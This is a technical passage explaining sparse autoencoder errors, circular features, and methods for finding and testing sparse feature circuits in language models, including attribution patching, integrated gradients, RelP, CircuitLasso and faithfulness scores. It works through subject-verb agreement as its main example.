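A missing feature produces linear error. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature with direction d, and d is at right angles to everything else, the error contains d whenever the feature is present, and the dot product of the activation with d gives the exact amount. Interference produces nonlinear error, as in the earlier colour example, where the autoencoder reconstructed pure red and pure green perfectly but rebuilt only half of red plus green. A linear function that predicts no error for red and none for green must also predict none for their sum, so it misses this error.

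The distinction matters because adding latents should mainly remove linear error. In Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error was harder to reconstruct with a new autoencoder than linear error, and its size was harder to predict from the activation. Both findings suggest that it contains fewer features that lack a latent. Nonlinear error still damaged the language model's predictions in proportion to its size. As dictionaries grew, the total error followed a power law plus a constant, much like the floor that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. An error that more latents do not remove would produce such a floor. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reduced nonlinear error somewhat by using autoencoders trained on earlier components of the model.

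Squared error also ignores the direction of an error, so it understates the damage a reconstruction does. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction harms a model's predictions more than replacing it with a random point equally far from the original. One plausible reason is that a random error spreads over all directions. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, any single direction receives on average only 1/768 of a random error's squared length, so little of it falls on the directions that affect the next token. A reconstruction error consists of whatever the autoencoder missed or misjudged, which may include information the model uses.

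### Features that need more than one direction

Some of what the model represents may not fit the assumption that each feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, an idealised version places day j at

(cos(360° × j/7), sin(360° × j/7))

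Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Neither coordinate is enough on its own, since Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. Together, they make calendar arithmetic simple, because moving forward two days, including from Sunday to Tuesday, is a rotation by about 103 degrees.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an autoencoder can represent such a circle. First, a small group of latents can span the plane. With four latents pointing up, down, left and right, Wednesday is 0.97 of "up" plus 0.22 of "left". The reconstruction is exact, but "up" is active on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and a label based on those days would miss its role as a coordinate. Alternatively, the autoencoder can tile the circle with seven latents, one for each day.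 Each latent then has an obvious label, but researchers can recover the fact that the days form a cycle only by comparing the latents' directions.

Paulo and Belrose suggest that curved features could also explain some of the differences between training runs, because each run may divide the same curve differently. Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. If neighbouring features tend to be active together, with strengths that change gradually, the activations trace a curve even when the features' directions are unrelated. Small sets of latents in their autoencoders recovered such curves for dates and colour codes. The dispute is partly about what counts as a feature, but either way a researcher has to examine several latents together to understand the concept.

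### Whether the model depends on a latent

Latents that respond to a single word are the easiest to test for a causal role, because the researcher knows which output to measure. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents in six language models for those tied to one word and its variants. They ablated each of these latents separately, leaving the error term in place, and measured the change in its word's logit. For comparison, they ablated other latents of similar strength from the same autoencoder.

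Ablating single-token latents lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the comparison latents in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of language model and autoencoder collection. The effect remained significant in eight of nine cases when the comparison latents were matched for how closely their directions resembled the word's embedding, so selecting latents with that resemblance does not fully explain it.

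The word "necessary" may overstate many of these effects. Ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the latents for numbers, but for only 13% of those for ordinary nouns. In late layers, ablation changed the output directly, while in early layers it had little direct effect on the logit but disturbed later layers 4 to 16 times as much. Liu and Deng found a related pattern when they compared latents in Llama-3.1-8B with the model's vocabulary, where early latents tended to detect particular input tokens and late ones to promote particular output tokens.

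The results also differed between autoencoder collections. Cho and colleagues checked how far the word fell in a ranking of candidate words read directly from the same layer. With Llama Scope, 96 to 98% of the words stayed within about twice their original rank, so other parts of the activation evidently carried the same information. With Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models, only 62 to 71% did. The collections cover different language models, which may explain part of the gap.

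Two comparisons within the same language models gave opposite results. For 627 matched words in Gemma models, ablating a BatchTopK latent disturbed later layers more than ablating its *Gemma Scope* counterpart, which uses JumpReLU. But in a controlled test on one layer, with dictionaries of equal size, ablating JumpReLU latents worsened the word's rank more than ablating TopK latents. The activation function alone therefore cannot explain the differences, and Cho and colleagues suspect other training choices, such as the data or the dictionary size. They recommend repeating any ablation test after switching to another collection of autoencoders, because a latent that matters in one may have a redundant counterpart in the other.

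## How a sparse feature circuit is found

Ablating a latent can show that it matters for an output, but researchers trying to explain a behaviour don't know in advance which latents to ablate. Marks and colleagues' algorithm estimates the effect of every latent on a chosen output, keeps the latents with large effects, and then estimates how those latents affect one another.

Finding a sparse feature circuit requires a language model, a set of autoencoders, a dataset and an output measure m. The original work used Pythia-70M and 19 ReLU autoencoders. One covers the token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up at the start, and the others cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in each of the six layers. Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents, for a total of about 620,000 per token. The ICLR 2025 version of the paper adds Gemma 2 2B, with JumpReLU autoencoders from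 *Gemma Scope*. The method would also work with TopK autoencoders.

The dataset usually consists of pairs of texts that differ in one respect. In one of the paper's examples, the "clean" text is "The teacher" and the "patch" text is "The teachers". The output measure is

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

which rises as "are" becomes more probable relative to "is".

### Adding latents and error terms to the model

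A language model doesn't compute an autoencoder's latents when it processes text, so Marks and colleagues add them to the computation. They replace each activation x with x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the reconstruction from the latents and ε is the reconstruction error. This sum equals the original activation, so the model's predictions stay the same. Researchers can then change a single latent or error term and let the model recompute everything after it. The nodes of the circuit are these latents and error terms, each at a particular token position. A latent is a single number, while an error term is a vector the same size as the activation.

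Without the error terms, later layers would receive x̂ instead of x, and the circuit would describe a model that predicts worse than the original. The errors of the Pythia autoencoders made up only 1 to 15% of the variance, but replacing the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, lowering the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 21 to 44%. Using all 19 reconstructions at once would raise the loss further. Keeping the error terms also shows how much of a behaviour the latents leave unexplained, since an error term with a large effect appears in the circuit as an unlabelled node.

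*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on a related method, points out a drawback of error nodes. The worse an autoencoder is, the more information ends up in its error term, which counts as only one node. If all of an autoencoder's latents were dead, the error term would contain everything except a constant, and a circuit of a few error nodes would reproduce the model perfectly while explaining nothing. A small circuit is therefore impressive only if it doesn't rely heavily on error nodes.

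### The indirect effect

The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when the model processes the clean text but a takes its value from the patch text:

IE(a) = m(clean text, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean text)

The term comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Here the cause is the change from "teacher" to "teachers", and the intermediate step is the node.

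Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" a probability of 0.02, so m = ln(0.02/0.20) = −2.3. A latent for plural nouns has the value 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers". Setting that latent to 3 while keeping the text "The teacher" changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.05, so m = ln(0.05/0.15) = −1.1. The latent's indirect effect is the increase in m, which is 1.2.

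A latent that has the same value in both texts has an indirect effect of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. For example, a latent for "a verb comes next" might be necessary for predicting either "is" or "are", but it would not appear in this circuit. A circuit found using contrasting pairs therefore covers only how the model chooses between the two outputs.

When a text has no natural contrasting text to pair it with, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead of a patch value, so the indirect effect is the effect of ablating the node. The circuit can then include latents that a contrasting pair would cancel out.

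### Attribution patching

Calculating indirect effects exactly requires a separate run of the model for every node. Most latents are zero in both texts and don't need to be tested, but the 19 Pythia autoencoders together still average nearly 1,900 active latents per token. A single pair of short sentences would require thousands of runs, and a dataset can contain hundreds of pairs.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much faster approximation, which multiplies the gradient by the change in the node's value:

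IE(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

One forward pass on each text records the values, and one backward pass on the clean text gives the gradients for all nodes. These three passes are enough for any number of nodes.

If g is the gradient of m with respect to the whole activation, the gradient for latent i is g·dᵢ. Take an activation with two dimensions and g = (0.5, 0.2):

| Node | Direction | Change from clean to patch | Estimated effect |
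|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, 0) | +2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Latent 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 |
| Error term | none | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

The estimates add up to 1.0, which is also the dot product of g and the change in the whole activation, (2.2, −0.5). Attribution patching therefore divides all of the estimated effect of an activation among its latents and its error term.

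Calculating these gradients requires two adjustments. If the error term is computed as x − x̂, raising a latent raises x̂ and lowers the error term by the same amount. Their sum stays constant, so every latent has a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error term as a constant in the backward pass. This distorts the gradients for earlier layers, because those layers can now affect the activation only through the autoencoder. The second adjustment corrects the distortion by copying the gradient at the reassembled activation directly to the original one, as if the autoencoder were not there.

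### Integrated gradients

A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, so attribution patching can fail when the change is large and the output does not respond evenly to it. Suppose that

m = ReLU(a − 2)

and that a is 0 in the clean text and 3 in the patch text. The true effect is ReLU(1) − ReLU(−2) = 1. But at a = 0 the output is flat, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching gives 0 × 3 = 0.

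Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over N points between the two values:

IE(a) ≈ (1/N) × (sum of ∂m/∂a over the N points) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Marks and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points, starting at the patch value and stopping one step before the clean value. In the example these are 3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and so on down to 0.3. The gradient is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the other six, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This is slightly too high because four of the ten points fall in the one-third of the path where the output responds. With 100 points the estimate would be 1.02. The formula in the 2024 preprint leaves out the division by N, which would make the ten-point result 12. The ICLR version includes it.

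Marks and colleagues compared both approximations with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was generally accurate for latents and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was considerably more accurate there, so they used it in their experiments.

Integrated gradients also takes much more compute than attribution patching. Nodes that cannot affect one another can share a run, but nodes in successive parts of the model need separate runs, because moving an earlier node along its path would also change the later ones. Pythia's attention and MLP layers take the same input and work in parallel, so Pythia-70M has 13 successive stages, one for the embeddings and two for each of the six layers. With ten points per stage, integrated gradients takes about 130 forward and backward passes, while attribution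 patching takes three passes in total. The number of passes for integrated gradients grows with the depth of the model and the number of points, but not with the number of latents in each stage.

### From nodes to edges

An edge connects an upstream node u to a downstream node v. To define its weight, Marks and colleagues set u to its patch value, keep all nodes between u and v at their clean values, and compute the resulting value of v. The weight is the change in m when v is set to this value in an otherwise clean run. It measures how much u affects m through its direct effect on v.

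The linear approximation multiplies three numbers:

weight(u → v) ≈ (∂m/∂v) × (direct ∂v/∂u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

The direct derivative treats every node between u and v as a constant. Suppose that u affects v both directly and through an intermediate node w:

w = u

v = 2u + 3w

Let u rise by 1 from the clean text to the patch text, and let ∂m/∂v be 0.5. The weight of the edge u → v is calculated with w held constant, because the path through w has its own edges. The derivative of v with respect to u is then 2, so the weight is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. The edge u → w has a weight of 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5. The two weights add up to 2.5, which is the indirect effect of u. If w could vary, the derivative would be 2 + 3 = 5 and the edge u → v would have a weight of 2.5, so the path through w would be counted twice.

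The preprint computes the direct derivative by subtracting the product of the derivatives along the path through w from the full derivative, which also gives 5 − 3 × 1 = 2. The ICLR version instead blocks the gradient at the intermediate nodes during the backward pass.

In Pythia-70M, edges lead from the residual stream to the next attention and MLP layers, from those layers to the next residual stream, and directly from one residual stream to the next. Longer edges are unnecessary because the latents and error term of a residual stream together contain everything that later layers receive. Only the edges between two residual streams require removing indirect paths, because the same information can also pass through the attention or MLP layer between them.

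If v is an error term, it has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, so calculating their derivatives one by one would take 512 backward passes. Marks and colleagues instead calculate g = ∂m/∂v, treat g as a constant, and run a second backward pass from the single number g·v, which gives the required product in two passes.

The edge formula uses gradients at the clean values, so it misses edges into any latent that is inactive in the clean text. The plural latent in the earlier example is zero on "The teacher", and ReLU is flat below zero, so every edge into that latent gets a weight of zero from this pair, even though the latent's own effect is 1.2. Reversed pairs, with "The teachers" as the clean text, can recover the missing edges. A TopK autoencoder has the same problem with latents outside the top k.

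### Averages and thresholds

The algorithm next combines the effects from all examples. If every text follows the same template, such as "The athlete that the managers like", words in the same position have the same role. In that case, Marks and colleagues treat a latent at each position as a separate node and average its effect over the examples. A latent for plural nouns can then be one node at the position of "athlete" and another at the position of "managers", with different effects.

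For texts without a shared template, the method adds up a latent's effects over all positions in each text, then averages these sums over texts. If a latent has effects of 0.3 and 0.1 at two positions in one text and 0.2 at one position in another, its sums are 0.4 and 0.2, and its score is 0.3. The resulting circuit does not show where in the text the latent acts.

For each pair, m is the log probability of the verb that fits the patch text minus that of the verb that fits the clean text. This keeps effects from cancelling when they are averaged. If m were always log P(are) − log P(is), a latent that carries the subject's number could have an effect of +1 when the subject changes from singular to plural and −1 when it changes from plural to singular, whereas both effects are +1 when m is defined for each pair.

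Finally, the algorithm keeps nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold T_N in absolute value, and edges above a lower threshold T_E, so the circuit can include nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb. For sentences with a relative clause in Pythia-70M, the thresholds were 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. An effect of 0.1 on a difference of log probabilities changes the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities by about 10%. Marks and colleagues chose thresholds by hand to get circuits small enough for a person to label, so the size of a published circuit depends partly on how many nodes a person was willing to examine.

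Finding the edges takes additional compute because it requires backward passes from each downstream node. Filtering the nodes first makes this manageable. Training the autoencoders usually takes far more compute than any other step. For Pythia-70M, each autoencoder processed about 2 billion tokens. Researchers need to train them only once per language model, or not at all if someone has already released suitable ones.

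### Choosing latents together

Even with exact indirect effects, the algorithm can miss important nodes because it tests each node separately. Suppose m = min(1, a + b), and a and b are both 1. Setting only one of them to zero leaves m at 1, so both have an indirect effect of zero and neither enters the circuit. But setting both to zero reduces m to 0. This is a realistic concern for language models, since ablating one latent often has little effect when other parts of the activation carry the same information.

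*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* therefore selects latents jointly by training a mask over them. Each latent's mask setting can start between on and off, but gradually becomes one or the other. The mask is trained to use few latents while keeping the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers the same as in the full model. The experiments used four autoencoders about ten layers apart in the residual stream, without error nodes. On tests of Python code, subject-verb agreement and identifying the recipient in a sentence, masks recovered more of the model's performance than integrated gradients with the same number of latents.

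A mask could find latents that produce the right answer even though the full model doesn't rely on them. To test for this, the interim report also ablated the selected latents in the full model. Performance fell to near zero, as expected if the model relies on them, although circuits from integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better on this test. The masks are also less detailed than the circuits of Marks and colleagues, because they show what information the residual stream needs at four points but not which attention or MLP layers compute it.

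### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, try to make attribution patching more accurate without the extra passes of integrated gradients. Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

IE(a) ≈ ρ × (a_patch − a_clean)

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The method works backwards through the model, as an ordinary gradient computation does, but uses different rules for some nonlinear operations. These rules are designed to conserve relevance, so that the contributions of an operation's inputs add up to its output.

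| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the number it divides by as a constant |
| GELU or SiLU activation function | Write the function as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant |
| Multiplication by a weight matrix | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Multiplicative gate (one signal scales another) | Halve the gradient |

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, shows how attribution patching and RelP differ. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When x rises from −1 to 1, the output rises from −0.16 to 0.84, a change of 1. The gradient at −1 is −0.083, so attribution patching estimates a change of −0.083 × 2 ≈ −0.17, which has the wrong sign. RelP multiplies by Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16 instead of the gradient and estimates 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign.

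Layer normalisation rescales each activation to a standard size, so doubling an activation barely changes the normalised output, and the gradient in that direction is close to zero. Treating the divisor as a constant keeps the activation's contribution from vanishing. The gate rule halves the contribution of each factor in a product to prevent double counting. For 3 × 4 = 12, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 twice, or 24 in total, and halving brings the total back to 12.

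RelP also wrongly estimates an effect of zero in the earlier example with ReLU(a − 2). ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, and at a = 0 that factor is 0. Like attribution patching, RelP computes its coefficients only from the clean text, whereas integrated gradients also uses intermediate points between the clean and patched activations.

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the recipient of an object, as in the earlier example of Alice and Bob. They compared the estimates for whole activations with the exact effects. The table gives the correlations for three of the eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

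| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP was more accurate in almost every case, but its estimates for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, were still mediocre. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the true size would correlate perfectly with the true values, but a fixed threshold would then exclude nodes that belong in the circuit.

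Jafari and colleagues also repeated the subject-verb agreement experiment on Pythia-70M with the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues. RelP's circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those from ten-step integrated gradients, and somewhat more when the circuits left out the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers. RelP needed only two forward passes and one backward pass. This saving hardly matters for a model as small as Pythia-70M, but it is larger for deeper models. However, researchers have to choose suitable RelP rules for each model architecture. The experiments used no special rule for attention, where RelP's gains were generally smaller.

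### Finding circuits by regression

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid both interventions and gradients. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many texts, stores the latent values and uses linear regression to predict the latents of one layer from those of an earlier layer:

loss = ‖Z_later − AᵀZ_earlier‖² + λ‖A‖₁

Each column of Z contains the latent values for one text, averaged over its tokens. The matrix A contains a coefficient for every possible edge, and the L1 penalty sets most of them to zero. This regression method is the Lasso, and its shrinkage also affects ReLU autoencoders. The order of the layers determines the direction of each edge. A similar regression links the latents to the output.

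CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. On 17 test cases from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, it took 16 seconds on average, compared with 34 for attribution patching and 49 for integrated gradients. Yin and colleagues did not time RelP, but RelP needs the same number of passes as attribution patching, so CircuitLasso would probably be about twice as fast. These tests used the models' own components, not latents.

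Yin and colleagues describe CircuitLasso as comparable in accuracy to integrated gradients. On the 16 synthetic cases, CircuitLasso averaged 2.4 errors per circuit, counting both missing and extra edges, and integrated gradients averaged 2.2. But the true circuits averaged only 3.3 edges, so a method that returned no edges would have averaged 3.3 errors. The benchmark therefore shows that the two methods perform similarly, but it doesn't show that either recovers circuits well.

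To find circuits of latents, Yin and colleagues used 8,551 sentences from a dataset about grammatical acceptability and the TopK autoencoders that Gao and colleagues had trained on GPT-2 small. Each latent in the later layer had 32,768 possible predictors, almost four times the number of sentences, so the result depends heavily on the penalty. Some edges are plausible. For example, one path connects latents for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12.

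Another edge leads from a latent for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" latent in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, probably because the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. Researchers can avoid this error by measuring indirect effects, because they change one node while keeping the text the same. Regression on stored values cannot separate co-occurrence from influence, and Yin and colleagues warn against treating its coefficients as exact causal effects. It could still quickly produce a list of candidate edges, which researchers could then test by intervening on the model.

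## Testing a circuit: the case of subject-verb agreement

The search for a circuit produces a list of nodes whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. It doesn't show whether those nodes can produce the behaviour together, or how much of the behaviour would remain without them. Marks and colleagues tested both on subject-verb agreement, the rule that requires "the key is" but "the keys are". The correct verb form is always clear, and the model often has to ignore a nearer noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", where "cabinet" is singular.

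### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m be the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, averaged over a set of sentences. (The circuit search subtracts them in the opposite order, which doesn't change the scores below.) The faithfulness of a circuit C is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the value for the full model. For m(C), researchers set every node outside the circuit to its average over the dataset. For m(∅), the empty circuit, they set every node to its average. They calculate a separate average for each position in the sentence, so even the empty circuit retains what all the sentences have in common, such as having a noun in second place.

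Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.8, so it accounts for 80% of the difference in m between the full model and the empty circuit.

Completeness is the same score for everything outside the circuit (its complement). Researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If m then falls to 0.85, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/3.5 = 0.1. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0. Either score can fall below 0 or above 1. For example, faithfulness exceeds 1 if the ablated nodes were pushing the model towards the wrong verb.

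A circuit can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, two nodes, a and b, might both equal 1 until ablation sets them to 0. If m = min(1, a + b), a circuit containing only a has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst value here, because b alone also gives m = 1. If m = a × b, the same circuit has an ideal completeness of 0, because ablating a makes m equal 0, but its faithfulness is also 0, because ablating b does too.

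### Four tasks and their circuits

Marks and colleagues adapted sentences from earlier work by Finlayson and colleagues into pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They covered four grammatical structures:

| Task | Example and choice of verb | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" (is/are) | Match the verb to the noun just before it |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" (likes/like) | Match the verb to the clause's own subject, "managers" |
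| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" (do/does) | Return to "athlete" after the clause ends |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" (has/have) | Ignore the noun in the phrase, "cars" |

"Sparse Feature Circuits" searched for circuits on one part of the data and tested them on another. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, averaged over the four tasks. When the same algorithm selected neurons instead of latents, it needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the performance. The larger Gemma 2 2B required about 500 nodes with latents, or about 50,000 with neurons.

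This comparison favours latents in two ways. First, the neurons included single coordinates of the residual stream and of attention outputs, which are poor units for an explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on this benchmark. Second, the latent circuits contain error nodes, each of which can carry far more information than a neuron.

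Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did moderate damage. Removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited its performance however many latents the circuit contained. Without these nodes, all later layers lose whatever the residual stream's latents fail to reconstruct. The preprint also reports that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better autoencoders, which suggests that this share could measure an autoencoder's quality.

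In the completeness test, ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error terms left in place. Getting the same result with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. As the a × b example shows, breaking one step in a chain is enough to do this, so a circuit can score well on completeness without containing the whole chain. The result still suggests that the error terms do not carry a complete second copy of the number information.

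The faithfulness scores also leave out the beginning of the circuit. Nodes in early layers mostly process specific words, and the test sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit. A circuit found with "athlete" and "managers" may lack the early latents for "secretaries", even if its later latents work for any plural noun. Marks and colleagues therefore ignored the first third of each circuit, measuring faithfulness only from layer 2 onward in Pythia-70M, so the scores do not measure how the model first detects that a noun is plural.

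For Pythia, people also rated how interpretable individual units were on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Units | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random neurons | 32.6 |
| Top 30 neurons for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 |
| Random latents | 52.8 |
| Top 30 latents for the same task | 62.3 |

The raters were machine learning researchers from one Slack channel for people interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have disagreed more. The raters also tended to describe topics, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns, which is a particular weakness when the circuit is about grammar.

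### Inside the relative clause circuit

Marks and colleagues labelled the nodes of small circuits by hand to see how the models solve the task. Their main example is agreement across a relative clause. After "The girls that the teacher sees", Pythia-70M has to predict "have" rather than "has", even though the closer noun, "teacher", is singular.

One group of latents detects a plural noun at "girls", and others detect the start of a relative clause at the next word, "that". Attention then moves the information that "girls" is plural to "sees", where the clause ends. There, verb form latents, which respond to anything that predicts a plural verb, raise the probability of "have". The circuit also has a simpler path, in which number detectors promote matching verb forms without involving the clause detectors.

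Gemma 2 2B uses the same two paths, plus latents that track a noun phrase's grammatical number. One of these latents is active throughout a phrase whose main noun is plural, except on a singular phrase inside it. In "The girls that the teacher sees", it would be active on "girls" and "that" but not on "the teacher". The latent promotes plural verbs at each position, most strongly at the last word of the noun phrase.

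In both models, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their latents, including many of the boundary detectors. This overlap is good evidence that the latents respond to something more general than one sentence pattern. The circuits for the other two tasks overlap less with these two, although many of the same number detectors and verb form latents appear in the circuit for simple agreement.

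The circuits for relative clauses have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both have a faithfulness of 0.21. Marks and colleagues aimed only for a faithfulness above 0.2, to keep the circuits small enough to label. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance on average, so the relative clause task probably needs more nodes than the others.

With 86 nodes, a person can follow the path from "girls" to "have", but nearly four fifths of the model's performance depends on nodes outside the diagram. Those nodes might do the same things as the labelled ones, with more number detectors and verb form latents, or they might follow a different method that nobody has described. Lowering the threshold would raise the faithfulness, but each added node has a smaller estimated effect and still needs a label. Some nodes have no labels, including the error nodes and, in Gemma's autoencoders,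 latents that are active mainly on the marker that opens a text. These latents can have large effects on the output, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them.

### What the scores depend on

Faithfulness depends on how researchers ablate the remaining nodes. Suppose that m = p × v. Latent p is 0 after a singular subject and 3 after a plural one, and latent v, which signals that a verb comes next, is always 2. Consider a circuit that contains only p, tested on plural sentences, where the full model has m = 6:

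| Ablation | Circuit | Empty circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | (6 − 3)/(6 − 3) = 1 |
| Zero | 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | (0 − 0)/(6 − 0) = 0 |

Both scores are valid because average ablation tests whether the circuit contains what distinguishes singular from plural sentences, while zero ablation also tests whether it contains everything else the prediction needs. Marks and colleagues used average ablation for agreement and zero ablation for texts that had no natural counterpart to contrast with, so faithfulness scores for the two kinds of circuit would not be comparable.

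The average of 1.5 is also a value that p never takes on a real sentence. Testing a small circuit means replacing hundreds of thousands of latents with their averages at once, which produces activations unlike any the model normally computes. Performance may fall because later layers respond badly to these unfamiliar inputs, not because the ablated nodes carried information about the subject.

This problem complicates the result about error nodes. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, repeated the relative clause experiment on Gemma 2 2B. As in the original work, removing residual error nodes did far more damage than removing the other error nodes. One commenter suggested that the error terms might matter only because activations without them differ from what later layers normally receive. But the study had also replaced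 error terms with their values from the contrasting sentence, which made the other verb form more likely. Unusual activations alone would not explain this shift, so the error terms probably carry some information about the subject's number. The project's working hypothesis is that they contain intermediate steps in computing later latents.

In the same study, the average faithfulness hid large differences between sentences. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes averaged 0.83, but some sentences had scores far outside the range from 0 to 1. On most of these, the full model barely preferred the correct verb, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was close to zero. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences with a strong preference (m above 4), the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the other half.

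The near-zero denominators affect Marks and colleagues' formula less because it averages m over the sentences before dividing. Suppose the circuit gives m = 1 on two sentences, the full model gives 0.1 on one and 5 on the other, and the empty circuit gives 0 on both. The separate faithfulness scores are 10 and 0.2, which average 5.1. Averaging m first gives 1/2.55 = 0.39. This score is more stable, but it would still hide a circuit's failure on half the sentences. The AI Safety Camp project also selected nodes by attribution patching instead of integrated gradients, and its participants make no claim about the original scores.

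A circuit found on one template might not work on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this with circuits made of GPT-2's own components, on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of −0.62 on sentences with three. But its faithfulness was only 0.07 on the sentences it came from, so it was a poor circuit, and its failure is little evidence about whether good ones transfer. The latents shared by the agreement circuits are more encouraging, though they also come from template sentences.

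### Parasite features

An intervention can also appear to reveal a mechanism that the model does not have. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with an invented grammar rule in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. A competent English model does not follow this rule, but its activations could contain one direction that records the subject's gender without affecting the verb, and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

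With invented numbers, write the activations as (gender, number), where a number of −1 produces a singular verb and 1 a plural verb:

the man = (−2, −1)

the woman = (2, −1)

A researcher now tests the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. "The man" has the value −3/√2 along this direction, and "the woman" has 1/√2. Giving "the man" the value for "the woman" adds 2 to both coordinates, so the activation becomes (0, 1) and the model predicts a plural verb. Gender does not control the verb in this model, and the experiment seems to show that it does only because of the direction the researcher chose.

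Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, because it reads from one direction and acts through another. They found examples in real models, for both agreement and two-digit addition, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping values along it has the effect a hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a related illusion, in which the direction that changes the output is inactive on all normal inputs until the intervention activates it. Both directions in a parasite feature are active in normal use, so checking for unfamiliar activations might not expose it.

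Sparse feature circuits, which Sutter and colleagues did not include in these experiments, should be less vulnerable because an autoencoder learns its directions from activations alone, without searching for ones that produce a desired output. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents can mix features that tend to occur together. If the decoder direction of a gender latent also contained some of the number direction, other latents or the error term would normally cancel that part. Changing only the gender latent would disrupt this cancellation and alter the verb. Even an exactly calculated indirect effect could therefore reflect a flaw in the autoencoder instead of a step in the model's computation.

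### Later studies of grammatical number

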